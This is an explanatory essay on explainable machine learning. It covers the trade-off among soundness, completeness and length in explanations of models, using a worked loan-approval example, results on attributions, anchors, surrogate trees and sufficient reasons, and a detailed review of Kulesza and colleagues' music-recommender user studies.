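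These problems also occur beyond toy models. In *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022) studied methods that satisfy the completeness axiom and also treat separate effects separately, as both SHAP and integrated gradients do. They proved that when the possible models are as varied as neural networks, infinitely many pairs of them share the same attributions but respond completely differently to a change in a feature. A positive attribution therefore doesn't guarantee that increasing the feature would increase the output, and an attribution of zero doesn't guarantee that changing it would have no effect. Without further knowledge of the model, someone using the attributions to answer such questions can't be sure of doing better than guessing.

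This result is about what attributions can guarantee, and they still work well for some models, such as linear models, which add up a separate contribution from each feature. But Bilodeau and colleagues also found failures in tests on eight standard datasets. They recommend deciding on the question first and then running the model repeatedly on changed inputs. To find out which single change would get the refused applicant approved, the lender needs only three runs, one each for savings, income and debt.

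Sundararajan and colleagues acknowledged that they had not addressed the interactions between features or the logic the network uses. The multiplying model's logic consists entirely of an interaction between features.

### What common explanations leave out

Xuan, Sokol and colleagues (2025), in *Leveraging Complementary AI Explanations to Mitigate Misunderstanding in XAI*, compared what ten types of explanation provide with what they leave unstated. Eight of them are:

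| Explanation | What it provides | What it leaves unstated |
|---|---|---|
| Partial dependence plot | A feature's overall effect on the output | How features interact; what happens in individual cases |
| Surrogate rules or tree | An approximation of the model's overall behaviour | How closely the surrogate matches the model; how features are related |
| Global feature importance | How important each feature is overall | Its importance in one case; how features interact |
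| Counterfactual | Changes that would alter one prediction | How those changes would affect other predictions |
| Feature attribution | Each feature's contribution to one prediction | How features interact; their overall importance |
| Nearest neighbours | The training cases most similar to the input | Patterns across the whole model |
| Influence function | How much one training case affected a prediction | How the data and features interact to affect predictions |
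| Prototypes and criticisms | Typical cases and exceptions | Broader patterns; how well the model generalises |

Several of these, including both kinds of feature importance, leave out interactions between features. The refused applicant needs to know about interactions more than anything else, since her high debt matters only because her savings are low.

A surrogate covers every input, so it looks complete, but it doesn't show where it disagrees with the model. Someone who reads "approved if income is high" can't tell that the rule gives a different result from the model for 20 applicants unless the lender says so.

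The right-hand column could be much longer. Xuan and colleagues consider it impractical to warn readers about every omission, because so many warnings would overwhelm them. They propose instead adding a complementary explanation that supplies the information readers are likely to infer wrongly.

### Is a printed copy of the model complete?

The lender could avoid leaving anything out by printing the model itself. The printed approval rule gives the model's decision for every possible applicant, so no explanation could cover more inputs.

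Even this copy leaves out some information that the other explanations give. The refused applicant's attribution for debt, −0.49, depends on how many of the hundred applicants had each combination of savings, income and debt, and the rule doesn't include those counts. If the lender applied the same model to a richer group of people, her attributions would change even though the rule stayed the same. Someone who wants to know which feature did most to separate her from the average applicant also needs information about the other applicants.

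For a large neural network, the bigger problem is that a person can't use the copy without a computer. It would contain all the numbers needed to calculate any prediction, so an auditor could load them into a computer and test whatever applicants she liked. An applicant who received the same numbers on paper would learn almost nothing. If completeness is a relation between the explanation and the model, the copy is equally complete in both cases.

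Many people would hesitate to call a printout of a large network an explanation, because it discloses the model without making it intelligible. In *Explanatory anti-psychologism overturned*, Waskan, Harmon and Horne (2014) ran experiments on how scientists and people without scientific training use the word "explanation". Both groups expected an explanation to make its subject intelligible. Participants were more willing to say that a scientist's model "constitutes an explanation" if it had produced understanding than if it merely could have.

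### How people judge whether something is missing

Readers usually can't compare an explanation with the model, so they judge its completeness from the explanation alone. Korman and Khemlani cite a study by Zemla and co-workers in which people gave lower ratings to explanations that seemed more incomplete, with a correlation of −0.65.

Korman and Khemlani proposed that an explanation seems complete when a person can represent it as a single possible sequence of events, and incomplete when they have to keep two or more possibilities in mind. They call each of these representations a mental model, a narrower use of the term than a person's picture of a whole system. They asked 51 people to imagine they were teachers marking students' explanations of an event on a scale from 1 for "definitely incomplete" to 5 for "definitely complete". The events involved invented things, such as a factory device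 called a Zindo, so that participants couldn't rely on what they already knew. A second experiment with 50 people left out the shortest explanation.

| Explanation of C | Average rating, first experiment | Average rating, second experiment |
|---|---:|---:|
| A causes B, and B causes C | 3.56 | 3.26 |
| A causes C, and B causes C | 3.02 | 2.83 |
| A causes B, and A causes C | 2.84 | 2.64 |
| A causes C | 2.71 | – |

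In both experiments, people rated the chain as more complete than the other two-part explanations, even though all three contained the same number of statements. "A causes C" describes a single sequence, so its low rating went against the theory, and Korman and Khemlani had to treat it as an exception. People may also have rated "A causes B, and A causes C" low simply because the statement about B is irrelevant to C.

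If the preference for chains extends to explanations of models, it could be a problem for the lender. The lender's model has two separate routes to approval, so an accurate description has the structure "A causes C, and B causes C", which is one of the less popular ones. People might well find a chain such as "Your spending raised your debt, and your debt led to the refusal" more complete, even though its first half isn't about the model and it leaves out savings.

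People do notice some gaps. In *Explanatory Completeness*, participants in three experiments read chains of events and chose questions to ask about them, and they could detect missing links. *New theory on explanatory completeness*, which summarizes later work by Korman and Khemlani, reports that people preferred connected chains to pairs of unconnected statements such as "A causes X, and B causes C". But a missing link is visible because the statements on either side don't join up. If the lender never mentions savings, the rest of its explanation still fits together, so people may not notice the omission.

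People's expectations also matter. In the experiments in *Absence makes the trust in causal models grow stronger* (2022), removing something people expected to see from a diagram of causes and effects lowered their ratings of trust and other qualities, while removing something less widely known improved them. This is a problem for anyone explaining a model with a surprising fault, such as the husky classifier. Most people would expect an explanation to mention the animal, but few would notice if it left out the snow.

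Technical language can hide a gap in an explanation that readers would otherwise notice. In *How laypeople evaluate scientific explanations containing jargon*, Cruz and Lombrozo (2025) report nine experiments with 6,698 people. Some participants read circular explanations, such as one that said crushed candy can give off light because someone crushes it. People found this explanation more satisfying and thought it had fewer gaps when it included a phrase about colliding "charged leptons". Invented words such as "dryholysis" had the same effect, so people can't have been learning from the jargon. They seem to have assumed that it filled the gap. Jargon didn't make explanations more satisfying if they already described every step. Its effect on circular explanations was smaller when people tried to answer a follow-up question.

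Readers can also make the opposite mistake and think that an explanation leaves something out when it doesn't. Kulesza and colleagues gave all 17 participants a full list of the features that the music recommender could use, but every one of them assumed at some point that it used other information, such as the tone of the singer's voice. One participant who had read the list several times still asked whether the computer considered the lyrics, and had to read the list again before concluding that it probably didn't.

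The participants also had trouble separating completeness from soundness. On a 21-point scale, their ratings of the two differed by only 1.5 points on average. One group received the most complete information but the least sound account of how the recommender chose songs. They correctly doubted the account's accuracy, but also wrongly rated the explanations as incomplete. The groups were very small, so this is only weak evidence of how often people make this mistake. It suggests that when readers complain that an explanation is incomplete, a developer should also check whether they believe what it contains.

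## Why a short explanation of a complex model loses soundness or completeness

The lender's approval rule fits in one sentence, so the lender can explain its model with perfect soundness and cover every applicant. A lender whose model filled a thousand pages would have to leave some cases out of a refusal letter or describe others wrongly.

Soundness and completeness conflict only when the model is too complex to describe in full within the explanation's length limit. The trade-off is therefore among soundness, completeness and length.

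### Counting what a short explanation loses

Suppose the lender limits how many of the model's three features an explanation may name. For each applicant, the explanation either gives an answer ("approved" or "refused") or gives none. Its completeness is the share of applicants who get an answer, and its soundness is the share of those answers that match the model's decisions.

| Features named | Most applicants covered without a mistake | Most correct answers if it must cover all 100 |
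|---|---:|---:|
| None | 0 | 60 |
| Savings | 30 | 70 |
| Income | 0 | 80 |
| Debt | 0 | 70 |
| Savings and income | 60 | 90 |
| Savings and debt | 50 | 80 |
| Income and debt | 45 | 85 |
| All three | 100 | 100 |

Of the rules that use one feature, only the savings rule is never wrong, and it covers 30 people. At every other level of any single feature, the model approves some people and refuses others.

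If the explanation has to cover every applicant, income is the best feature to name, because the income rule is right about 80 of them. The lender has to decide whether it would rather leave applicants out or be wrong about them before it can pick the best feature. It could also compromise by saying that a high income leads to approval and giving no answer for low incomes. That explanation covers 60 applicants and is wrong about ten of them.

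Savings and income are the best pair of features for both purposes. The model approves all 30 people with high savings and refuses all 30 with low savings and low income, so these two features determine its decision for 60 applicants. It approves 30 of the other 40, who have low savings and high income, so an explanation that also gives "approved" as the answer for all 40 is right about 90 of the 100 applicants.

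The conflict disappears at three features, because the lender can then state the whole rule. If the model had used only savings, one feature would have been enough.

### The general argument

Rao (2025), in *The Limits of AI Explainability*, proved a general version of this using Kolmogorov complexity, which is the length in bits of the shortest computer program that produces a given function's outputs. If *f* is the model, *g* is an explanation that gives an answer for every input, and K is Kolmogorov complexity, then:

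if K(g) < K(f), then g(x) ≠ f(x) for at least one input x

If *g* agreed with *f* on every input, they would be the same function, and the short program for *g* would also be a program for *f*. Then *f* would have a program shorter than its shortest program, which is impossible.

The theorem guarantees only that the explanation and the model disagree on at least one input, which may be one that nobody will ever submit. It also doesn't apply to an explanation that covers only some inputs, and Rao shows that explanations of a limited region can be much simpler than the model. For example, "The model refuses people with low savings and high debt" is shorter than the lender's full rule and correct for everyone it covers.

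Most possible models have no short, exact description. A model that gives a yes-or-no answer from 20 yes-or-no features has 2²⁰, or 1,048,576, possible inputs, so there are 2 to the power of 1,048,576 possible models of this kind. There are at most 2ᵏ⁺¹ − 1 programs of *k* bits or fewer, so short programs can describe only a tiny fraction of these models, and nearly all the rest need about a million bits each. Trained models are usually far more regular than a function picked at random, however, so how much a short explanation must lose depends on the particular model.

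*Explaining Explanations* (2018), by Gilpin, Bau and colleagues, describes a trade-off between interpretability and completeness. An interpretable explanation is simple enough for a person to understand and uses words that mean something to that person. A complete explanation describes the system accurately, and it is more complete if it lets people anticipate the system's behaviour in more situations. Completeness in this sense includes soundness, so the savings rule and the income rule both count as incomplete, although an applicant might much prefer no answer to a false one.

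Gilpin and colleagues recommended judging an explanation method by how it performs at every level of detail, from simplest to most complete. They also considered it unethical to use a simplified description to increase trust when users can't understand its limitations.

### Anchors: fix the soundness, then look for coverage

An anchor is a rule that is enough to settle one prediction almost regardless of the other features. In *Anchors* (2018), Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin judged these rules by their coverage and precision. Precision is the share of cases satisfying the rule that get the same prediction as the case being explained. The method searches for the rule with the most coverage among those that meet a minimum precision, usually 95%. *Nothing Else Matters* (2016), an earlier version of the idea, also considered the reader's effort, which it estimated by the length of the rule.

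These are all the rules that the lender could build from the refused applicant's three features, measured on the hundred applicants:

| Rule | Applicants covered | Share refused |
|---|---:|---:|
| Low savings | 70 | 57% |
| High income | 60 | 17% |
| High debt | 30 | 67% |
| Low savings and high income | 40 | 25% |
| Low savings and high debt | 20 | 100% |
| High income and high debt | 15 | 67% |
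| All three | 10 | 100% |

Two rules reach 95%, and "low savings and high debt" covers more people than the other, so it is her anchor. If the lender required only 60%, her anchor would be "high debt", which is shorter and covers ten more people. But the model approves ten of the 30 people that rule covers.

A real model has far too many possible rules to check like this, and the method can only estimate precision by running the model on generated cases. The search works as follows:

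1. Start with an empty rule, which applies to every case.
2. Create candidates by adding one more condition that is true of the case.
3. Generate cases that satisfy each candidate and run the model on them. Concentrate the runs on the candidates that are hardest to rank, until the best ones are clear to within a set tolerance.
4. Keep the best ten candidates. If one meets the required precision with high confidence and covers more than any earlier anchor, record it.
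5. Repeat from step 2, dropping candidates that cover less than the recorded anchor, since adding conditions can never increase coverage.

Step 3 uses KL-LUCB, an algorithm for finding the best of several slot machines without wasting too many plays on the bad ones. According to *Understanding Post-hoc Explainers* (2023), the default software for text minimises the length of the rule instead of maximising coverage, because coverage can take a lot of computation to calculate and shorter rules tend to cover more.

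Ribeiro and colleagues compared anchors with LIME, their earlier method, which gives each feature a weight by fitting a simple linear model to the complex model's behaviour near one case. They recruited 26 people who had taken or were taking a machine-learning course. Participants predicted a model's outputs on new cases and could answer "I don't know". The results for two of the models, one predicting income and the other rearrest, were:

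| Model and explanation shown | Cases answered | Answers that were correct | Seconds per prediction |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Income, none | 79.6% | 54.8% | 29.8 |
| Income, one LIME explanation | 89.2% | 68.3% | 28.5 |
| Income, one anchor | 43.1% | 100.0% | 13.0 |
| Rearrest, none | 63.5% | 83.1% | 35.7 |
| Rearrest, one LIME explanation | 55.4% | 98.1% | 24.6 |
| Rearrest, one anchor | 24.6% | 97.8% | 14.4 |

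People who saw an anchor made fewer predictions, but the ones they made were almost always right. On the income model, LIME users predicted about 61% of all cases correctly and got about 28% wrong, while anchor users predicted 43% correctly and got none wrong. Which result is better depends on how harmful a wrong prediction is compared with no prediction.

The advantage was less consistent after a second explanation. On the income model, anchor users answered 62.3% of the cases, but their precision fell to 87.4%, slightly below LIME users' 89.9%. On the rearrest model, anchor users' precision stayed at 95.8%, while LIME users' fell to 72.9%. With only 26 people divided between the two methods, some of this variation could be due to chance.

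A single anchor often applies to few cases. In tests with simulated users on nine models, average coverage ranged from 1.1% to 28.6%. Coverage is lowest when a small change to the case would alter the prediction. One model gave a man a 57% chance of earning over $50,000, and the anchor for that prediction needed nine conditions, including his country, race, age range and occupation, so although it was sound, it applied to almost nobody else.

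### Surrogate trees and rule sets

A developer who wants an answer for every case can use a decision tree as the surrogate and let it grow until it is accurate enough. For the lender, the best tree with one level of questions is the income rule, which matches 80 of the 100 decisions. The best tree with two levels checks income first, then debt for people with high income and savings for people with low income, and it matches 95. A tree with three levels matches all 100.

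The two-level tree does better than the 90 in the earlier table because it can use different features for different people. It includes all three features, but each person answers at most two questions. The perfect tree checks savings, then income, then debt, and stops as soon as the decision is certain. Both trees contain three questions and four possible endings, so the perfect tree is longer only if the developer measures length by depth. The developer could have used the perfect tree by limiting the number of questions to three instead of limiting the depth to two.

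A larger model may not have a faithful tree that is easy to build and read. Gilpin and colleagues describe a method called DeepRED that can turn a deep neural network into a closely faithful tree, but the trees can be very large and take a lot of time and memory to build. In *A Theory of Interpretable Approximations*, Bressan, Cesa-Bianchi and colleagues (2024) proved that even a weak guarantee about how deep a tree of simple tests must be implies that some fixed depth is enough for any desired accuracy and any mix of cases. But a developer may not know that depth, and a tree that deep could still be too large for a person to read.

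Another approach is to optimise soundness, completeness and length together. In *Interpretable & Explorable Approximations of Black Box Models* (2017), Lakkaraju, Kamar and colleagues explained a model with two layers of if-then rules. The outer layer selects a group, such as people over 50, and the inner layer gives the rules for that group. Their method scores each possible set of rules on five quantities:

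- how often its rules disagree with the model
- how many cases at least one rule covers
- how many cases fall under more than one rule
- how many conditions it contains
- how often an inner rule repeats a feature from its outer condition

The developer assigns a weight to each quantity and sets firm limits on the number of rules, the number of groups and the length of a condition. Raising the weight on agreement makes the explanation sounder, and raising the weight on coverage makes it more complete. Finding the best set of rules is computationally hard, so the method uses a search that guarantees at least about a fifth of the best possible score. The experiments are more informative than this loose guarantee.

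The researchers used the method to explain a neural network that identified depression from the health records of about 33,000 people. With an average of ten conditions per rule, their explanation agreed with the network on about 85% of cases, while competing methods needed at least 20 conditions to do as well. Its rules covered between 95% and 98% of cases. Even with rules this long, the explanation disagreed with the network about roughly one person in seven.

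An explanation can mislead people even when all these quantities are optimised. *How do I fool you?* (2019) describes how researchers adapted MUSE, a later method of this kind, to construct misleading explanations. Like the rule about applying at a branch, such an explanation can have a high agreement score and still name the wrong features.

### Reasons that come with a proof

An anchor with 95% precision can still be wrong. Frost, Lipton and colleagues (2024) describe such a case in *Partially Interpretable Models with Guarantees on Coverage and Accuracy*, where someone is told they were refused a loan because their salary is $15,000, while another person gets a loan on $10,000. A sufficient reason rules this out because it is a set of feature values that guarantees the prediction, whatever values the other features take within an allowed range.

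For the refused applicant, low savings and high debt form a sufficient reason, because the model would refuse her at either level of income. The standard way to find such a reason, described in *Provably Explaining Neural Additive Models* (2026), is to start with all the features and remove them one at a time, putting a feature back if the prediction is no longer guaranteed without it.

The order in which features are removed can affect the result. For example, an applicant may have high savings, high income and low debt. If the lender tries removing savings first, income and debt still guarantee approval, and neither of them can then be removed. If it removes income first and then debt, only savings remain. Both reasons are minimal, meaning nothing more can be removed, but one is twice as long as the other. Finding the shortest reason is harder than finding a minimal one.

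For neural networks, the main difficulty is the computation needed to check the guarantee. *Explaining, Fast and Slow* (2025) notes that the check is NP-complete, so no known algorithm does it quickly in every case. The procedure also needs roughly one check per feature, which means up to 784 for an image of 28 by 28 pixels. The paper reduces the computation by merging parts of the network that behave alike, in a way that ensures a reason proved for the smaller network also holds for the original.

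More recent work has made these proofs more practical. *FAME* (Boumazouza, Elsaleh and colleagues, 2026) introduced a method that doesn't require choosing an order for removing features. On medium to large networks, it found smaller explanations in less time than VERIX+, an established method. *Explain Yourself, Briefly! Self-Explaining Neural Networks with Concise Sufficient Reasons* (2025) instead trains the network itself to produce short sufficient reasons along with its predictions.

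Developers can also shorten a reason by accepting a small chance of error. In tests on 50 images of handwritten digits, *Probabilistic Sufficient Explanations* (2021) found that making the guarantee even slightly probabilistic made the explanations much simpler. The resulting explanations are similar to anchors. A strict guarantee may also be limited, because proofs for neural networks often cover only small changes to the original input. A reason proved within that range could fail for a very different input.

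### Using a model simple enough to show whole

All these methods take the complex model as given. Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, argued that for decisions such as bail or medical treatment, developers should replace it with a model that people can read directly. This would remove the conflict because the new model would fit within the length limit. *What Makes a Good Explanation?* (2022) likewise finds a tension between faithfulness and complexity only when the explanation is less than the whole model.

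Rudin wrote that explanations of black boxes "must be wrong". If one were completely faithful, it would equal the original model, and nobody would need the original. This is a strong argument against surrogates that make a prediction for every case. It doesn't show that every explanation contains a falsehood, because a sufficient reason can be true even though it leaves out most cases.

She also argues that the replacement is often no less accurate. She compared COMPAS, a commercial risk score that US courts use, with three rules that a learning algorithm produced. COMPAS uses more than 130 factors. The rules predict arrest within two years for men aged 18 to 20, for people aged 21 to 23 with two or three earlier offences, and for anyone with more than three. COMPAS and the rules had similar error rates on data from Broward County, Florida.

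This comparison shows that a court could do without COMPAS, but it isn't a test of simple models against complex machine learning. Rudin points out that experts designed COMPAS by hand, and that it is a black box because it is secret. Her more relevant evidence is that different learning algorithms tend to perform similarly on tables of meaningful features. For example, in a 2018 credit-scoring competition that asked entrants to build a black box and then explain it, readable models performed as well as black boxes.

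She also gave a reason to expect this. Limited data often allows many different models with nearly the same accuracy, which she called a Rashomon set. If that set is large and varied, it probably includes a simple model. This makes it reasonable to look for one but doesn't guarantee that it exists.

Even a long model's decisions can sometimes have short explanations. Rudin describes a lender that refuses anyone who meets at least one of several hundred conditions, such as "at least four bad past trades". Any one condition that an applicant meets is a true and sufficient reason for refusing her, so the lender needs to show her only one. If she meets several, however, fixing only that one won't get her approved.

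### The objection about accuracy

Other researchers expect readable models to lose more performance. Wang and Lin, in *Hybrid Predictive Models*, wrote that some loss is often inevitable, especially when users have high standards for how understandable a model must be. *Interpreting Predictive Models* describes the loss as significant. Ribeiro and colleagues argued in 2018 that almost no readable rule-based system was suitable for text or images. Rudin partly answered this for images with a neural network that classifies a bird by comparing parts of it with parts of training photographs, and that is roughly as accurate as the network it was built from. It shows which comparisons it used, but it is too long to read as a whole.

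Hybrid models make it possible to measure how much a short explanation loses. A short list or tree of rules decides the cases it can handle, and a black box decides the rest. The rules are the model for the cases they decide, so they explain those decisions exactly. Frost and colleagues give an example in which three rules decided 63% of a set of mammogram cases, and the combined model's accuracy was within one percentage point of the neural network's.

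Frost and colleagues also proved a guarantee on length, coverage and mistakes together. If the best possible list has *k* rules, covers a share *c* of the cases and is wrong on a share *b* of those, their algorithm finds a list with at most 4*k* rules, coverage of at least *c*/2 and a mistake rate of at most 4*b*. For example, if a list of five rules could cover 60% of cases and be wrong on 2% of those, the algorithm might return 20 rules that cover 30% and are wrong on 8% of those. These mistakes are wrong predictions about the world, because the list makes predictions itself instead of describing a separate model.

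In *Partially Interpretable Decision Trees*, Schwartz, Berton and van Erven (2026) tested hybrids of decision trees and black boxes on 15 datasets. When they raised the minimum share of cases that the tree had to decide from 25% to 75%, average accuracy fell by between 1.4 and 2.1 percentage points, depending on how they built the tree. That loss is small for many purposes, though it could matter in a medical test. The experiment may overstate the loss, because they reduced every numerical feature to "above or below the median".

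They then tried identifying 200 species of bird from photographs. A neural network first detected 112 features that people can recognise. A tree with up to eight levels then either used those features to name the species or passed the photograph to a black box. The hybrid could explain 57% of its decisions and was as accurate as an existing model that also worked from recognisable features. But models that work from such features tend to be less accurate than an unrestricted black box, and the tree doesn't explain how the neural network detected the features.

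Suzuki and Wang (2026), in *Fundamental Limitation in Explaining AI*, argued that for complex tasks no choice of model can avoid the problem. They proved that, apart from small terms:

prediction error + length of a completely faithful explanation ≥ complexity of the task

Prediction error here is the logarithm of perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts the right output. The complexity of the task is the average length of the shortest program that turns an input into the right output. If the task is complex and the model predicts well, a completely faithful explanation must be long. Suzuki and Wang conclude that developers should explain only the parts of a system's behaviour that matter for its use.

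The inequality is weaker than that conclusion suggests. A program can always produce an output by storing a copy of it, so the minimum length is never much greater than the length of a typical output, which is a single bit for an approve-or-refuse decision. The result doesn't conflict with Rudin's claim about credit and bail, and it matters more for systems that write long texts or produce images. For tables of meaningful features, the evidence up to late 2026 supports trying a readable model first. Rudin proposed requiring organisations that introduce a black box to report how accurate readable models are on the same task, which would settle the question case by case.

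### The objection about readers

A model that is short enough to print may still be too difficult for its readers. Lakkaraju and colleagues tested this indirectly by giving each of 33 people one of three rule-based descriptions of the depression network and asking five questions about what followed from the rules. People who had an ordinary rule list, in which each rule applies only if all the earlier ones fail, answered 83.7% correctly and took about six minutes per question. Those who had the two-layer rules answered 94.5% correctly in less than half the time.

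These descriptions were surrogates, but reading one takes the same skills as reading a model made of rules. Rudin's three-rule replacement for COMPAS is also an ordinary rule list, although a much shorter one. Participants got about one answer in six wrong even with all the rules in front of them, so missing information can't explain the mistakes. In a further test with 11 people, the researchers rearranged the two-layer rules around the features mentioned in each question. Accuracy rose to 98.3%, and the average time fell to 78 seconds.

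## An experiment that varied soundness and completeness separately

People can misread even a complete explanation, so researchers have to test whether more soundness or completeness helps readers. Kulesza and colleagues ran such a test in 2013 with their music recommender. A year earlier, they had tested whether people without technical training could learn how a recommender works.

### Teaching people how a recommender works

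In *Tell Me More?* (2012), Kulesza, Stumpf and colleagues had 62 people use AuPair, an internet radio service the researchers had built, over five days. Users started a station by naming an artist. They could then steer it by rating songs, saying that a song was too mellow, or telling AuPair to prefer or avoid music matching a description.

All 62 participants had a 15-minute lesson on the controls, and 30 of them had another 15 minutes on how AuPair worked. For example, everyone learned that AuPair would play artists similar to the one they had named, but only those 30 learned that it found similar artists by comparing the words people use to describe them, with more weight on distinctive words. Someone who knows this can work out that "Merseybeat" will steer a station better than "oldies".

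The researchers then asked six multiple-choice questions. Each gave a goal, such as hearing more artists like the Beatles, and four actions to choose from. A right answer earned one to four points, depending on how many options the person felt able to rule out, and a wrong answer lost points in the same way. Scores could range from −24 to +24.

The taught group scored significantly higher, both straight after the lesson and five days later. Neither group's average score changed significantly over those five days, so people didn't learn how AuPair worked just by using it. But the untaught group's average confidence in their own account of the system rose from 4.5 to 5.25 on a 7-point scale, almost level with the taught group's 5.3. A researcher who had only asked people to rate their understanding on the last day would have found no difference between the groups.

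The two groups reported similar mental workloads, so the extra teaching didn't seem to burden people. Of the 30 people who received the extra teaching, 22 became more confident about using computers in general, compared with 16 of the other 32. That group wasn't significantly more satisfied with the playlists, though.

These results show that true information about a system can give people a better mental model of it, but the conditions were favourable. A person taught the lesson, and the researchers had planned it by describing how AuPair would respond to everything a user could do, which is close to what the questions tested. Few products come with a teacher, so in 2013 the researchers used printed sheets instead.

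### The recommender and its four sets of explanations

The 2013 recommender made a personal playlist for each participant:

1. The participant imagined an occasion for a playlist and named five artists to include.
2. The recommender searched the records of about 200,000 users of the music site Last.fm for the 15 whose listening best matched those artists. It then picked 20 other artists that these similar listeners often played.
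3. It collected the 25 most popular songs by each of the 20 artists, which gave 500 candidates.
4. It trained 100 decision trees to tell 1,500 favourite songs of the similar listeners from 1,500 favourites of dissimilar ones.
5. The trees voted on each candidate, and the eight songs with the most certain approval became the playlist.

The 17 participants were 10 women and 7 men aged 19 to 34, none with a background in computer science. Each listened to the playlist with a set of paper explanations. After every song, a researcher asked them why they thought the computer had recommended it. They completed a questionnaire at the end.

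The researchers randomly assigned each person to one of four sets of explanations:

| | Full and true | Full but simplified | True but incomplete | Middle |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 4 | 4 | 4 | 5 |
| Why this song? | Sample of the 100 trees | Tree with one feature | Sample of the 100 trees | One larger tree |
| Similar listeners shown | 15 | 15 | 5 | 10 |
| Certainty score | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |
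| Overview of the method | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| List of inputs | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |

The first row of explanations varied soundness. In one example, the true version stated that 93 of the 100 trees had predicted the participant would like a Nirvana song, and showed four of those trees. Each tree had a range of acceptable values for up to seven features. The middle and simplified versions each showed a surrogate tree instead. The next three rows varied completeness.

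### What the participants understood

The full-and-true group had three of the four highest scores for understanding the recommender. The best score in the study was 8.4 out of 10. The full-but-simplified group had the second-highest average, and the true-but-incomplete group had some of the worst scores.

Most of the group given the middle set of explanations scored near the bottom. Kulesza and colleagues had expected that set to be the best compromise, because they thought the most complete and sound explanations would overload people.

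The researchers also counted how often people mentioned song features that the recommender used, and how often they mentioned features that it didn't. The two groups with the most complete explanations averaged 5.5 correct mentions and 4.6 incorrect ones. The other two groups averaged 4.3 correct and 6.3 incorrect.

People with more complete explanations were also more likely to understand how the recommender chose artists. The overview seems to have helped, since half of the people who referred to it described the process correctly, a higher share than for any other sheet. The certainty score apparently added nothing, because only two people mentioned it, once each. A developer who wants to make an explanation more complete therefore has to choose what to add, because some additions help readers much more than others.

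Participants in the two high-soundness groups expressed uncertainty or asked for more detail an average of 7.0 times, compared with 3.3 times in the other groups. One woman, whose explanations were both sound and complete, kept flipping back through her old song sheets to look for recurring features. Another, whose explanations were sound but incomplete, said she was still trying to understand what her sheet meant.

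This uncertainty may not all have been harmful. Someone who says "I don't know how it combines these" may have a more accurate mental model than someone who confidently names the wrong feature. The group with the best scores was also one of the two that expressed so many doubts.

Kulesza and colleagues suspected that the complicated song sheets had distracted people from the other explanations. They reported that people in the high-soundness groups looked at the overview 0.8 times on average, compared with 1.4 times in the full-but-simplified group. But half of the people in the high-soundness groups never received an overview. If the average includes them, the other half looked at it about 1.6 times on average, slightly more than the full-but-simplified group.

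### The singer's voice

All 17 participants assumed at some point that the recommender used something that wasn't on the list of inputs, such as the singer's voice. Of the study's results, this one gives the most reason to doubt that adding true information will correct a mental model.

The list was true and relevant, and at least some participants read it carefully. But they still had to infer that the recommender used nothing else, which doesn't follow from a list of features. Participants may also have found it hard to believe that a system could choose music they liked without considering the voice or the lyrics, since most people know from experience that they like some songs for one or the other.

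The mistake was also easy to make because the recommender relied on other people's taste. The 15 similar listeners could hear the singers, and they may well have preferred a certain kind of voice. A participant could have correctly noticed that her playlist was full of husky singers but misunderstood why. This would matter if she wanted to find an unknown singer with the same kind of voice, because the recommender would never suggest one whom the similar listeners hadn't played.

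Participants didn't fully trust the explanations to be complete. When the final questionnaire asked whether the explanations included every important detail about why a song was recommended, the average answer was 13.0 on a scale where 21 meant "always". The full-and-true group averaged 18.0, which implies about 11.5 for everyone else. The full-but-simplified group had the same list of inputs, overview and number of similar listeners as the full-and-true group, so these alone didn't convince people that nothing was missing.

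### Why people talked about features and ignored the process

Participants talked much more about the song's features than about how the recommender used them. Some gave a single feature as the whole reason for a recommendation. One member of the full-and-true group noted that a song was at the bottom of the loudness scale and concluded, "that's why". The explanation she had been given was the most accurate in the study and showed several features in every tree. In the final questionnaire, only people from her group correctly described how the recommender chose songs, but even that group focused mostly on the features.

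Kulesza and colleagues offered two reasons. The song sheets were concrete, because they showed where the current song stood on each scale, while the overview was an abstract flow chart with no examples. The song sheets were also the only explanations that changed during the session. Participants got the others at the start and may have stopped looking at them because they contained nothing new.

The interview probably contributed as well. After each song, the researcher asked why the computer had recommended it, and "because it's quiet" is a natural answer. "Because 93 of 100 trees voted for it, after a search for people with similar taste" would have described the process better, but nearly the same answer applies to every song on the playlist. People who only have to explain individual recommendations have little reason to think about the process behind all of them.

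The researchers suggested letting users move from a concrete explanation to a more abstract one when they want it. They didn't test this.

### Trust, costs and benefits

The complete but simplified explanations made people suspicious. One participant couldn't understand why the sheets kept listing loudness but never energy "or like, anything else". The participant was right to be puzzled, because the real recommender did use other features.

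The researchers measured trust by adding people's ratings of how accurate and how complete the explanations were. The three lowest totals all came from the full-but-simplified group, and most of the highest came from the full-and-true group. These totals measure trust in the explanations, not in the recommender itself.

The full-but-simplified group trusted its explanations least but rated them most worth the effort. The researchers calculated this score from two questions about benefits, such as whether participants would spend as long learning about other recommenders, minus three ratings of mental demand, effort and frustration. The group's score was more than three times as high as those of the middle and true-but-incomplete groups. The full-and-true group also scored higher than those two.

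"Three times as high" sounds more impressive than it is, because the score is one set of ratings minus another. Its zero point is therefore arbitrary, and adding a question about benefits could make the ratio much smaller. Kulesza and colleagues also reported more mental demand when soundness was very low, so the result doesn't mean that people found the simplified explanations easy. It does count against the assumption that users will resent a longer explanation. However, these participants knew that their feedback might improve their recommendations, and the researchers cite earlier work in which people who couldn't control a system had very little interest in explanations of it.

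### Does completeness matter more than soundness?

Kulesza and colleagues concluded that completeness is more important than soundness. Their best evidence comes from comparing the group that got sound and complete explanations with the two groups whose explanations lacked one of those qualities. People whose explanations lacked completeness ended up with worse mental models than people whose explanations lacked soundness.

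Each of these comparisons involves eight people. With groups this small, one or two participants who are unusually patient or good at reading charts can change the order of the groups. Even if the explanations had made no difference, there would be about a 12% chance that one of the four groups would take at least three of the top four scores. The researchers called the study qualitative and reported no significance tests. They also hadn't predicted which group would do best, so the result is better treated as a hypothesis for a larger experiment. Wardatzky, Inel and colleagues (2024) surveyed 124 papers with user studies of recommender explanations and rarely found tests of whether users' characteristics affect how they see an explanation, so there is little basis for guessing how much the mix of people in each group mattered.

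The truer explanations also took much more effort to read, since they used four trees with up to seven features each instead of one tree with a single feature. People may have struggled with the amount of detail, and soundness may have had nothing to do with it. The 2026 experiment by Baer and colleagues is better evidence about soundness because it kept the overlay's appearance constant.

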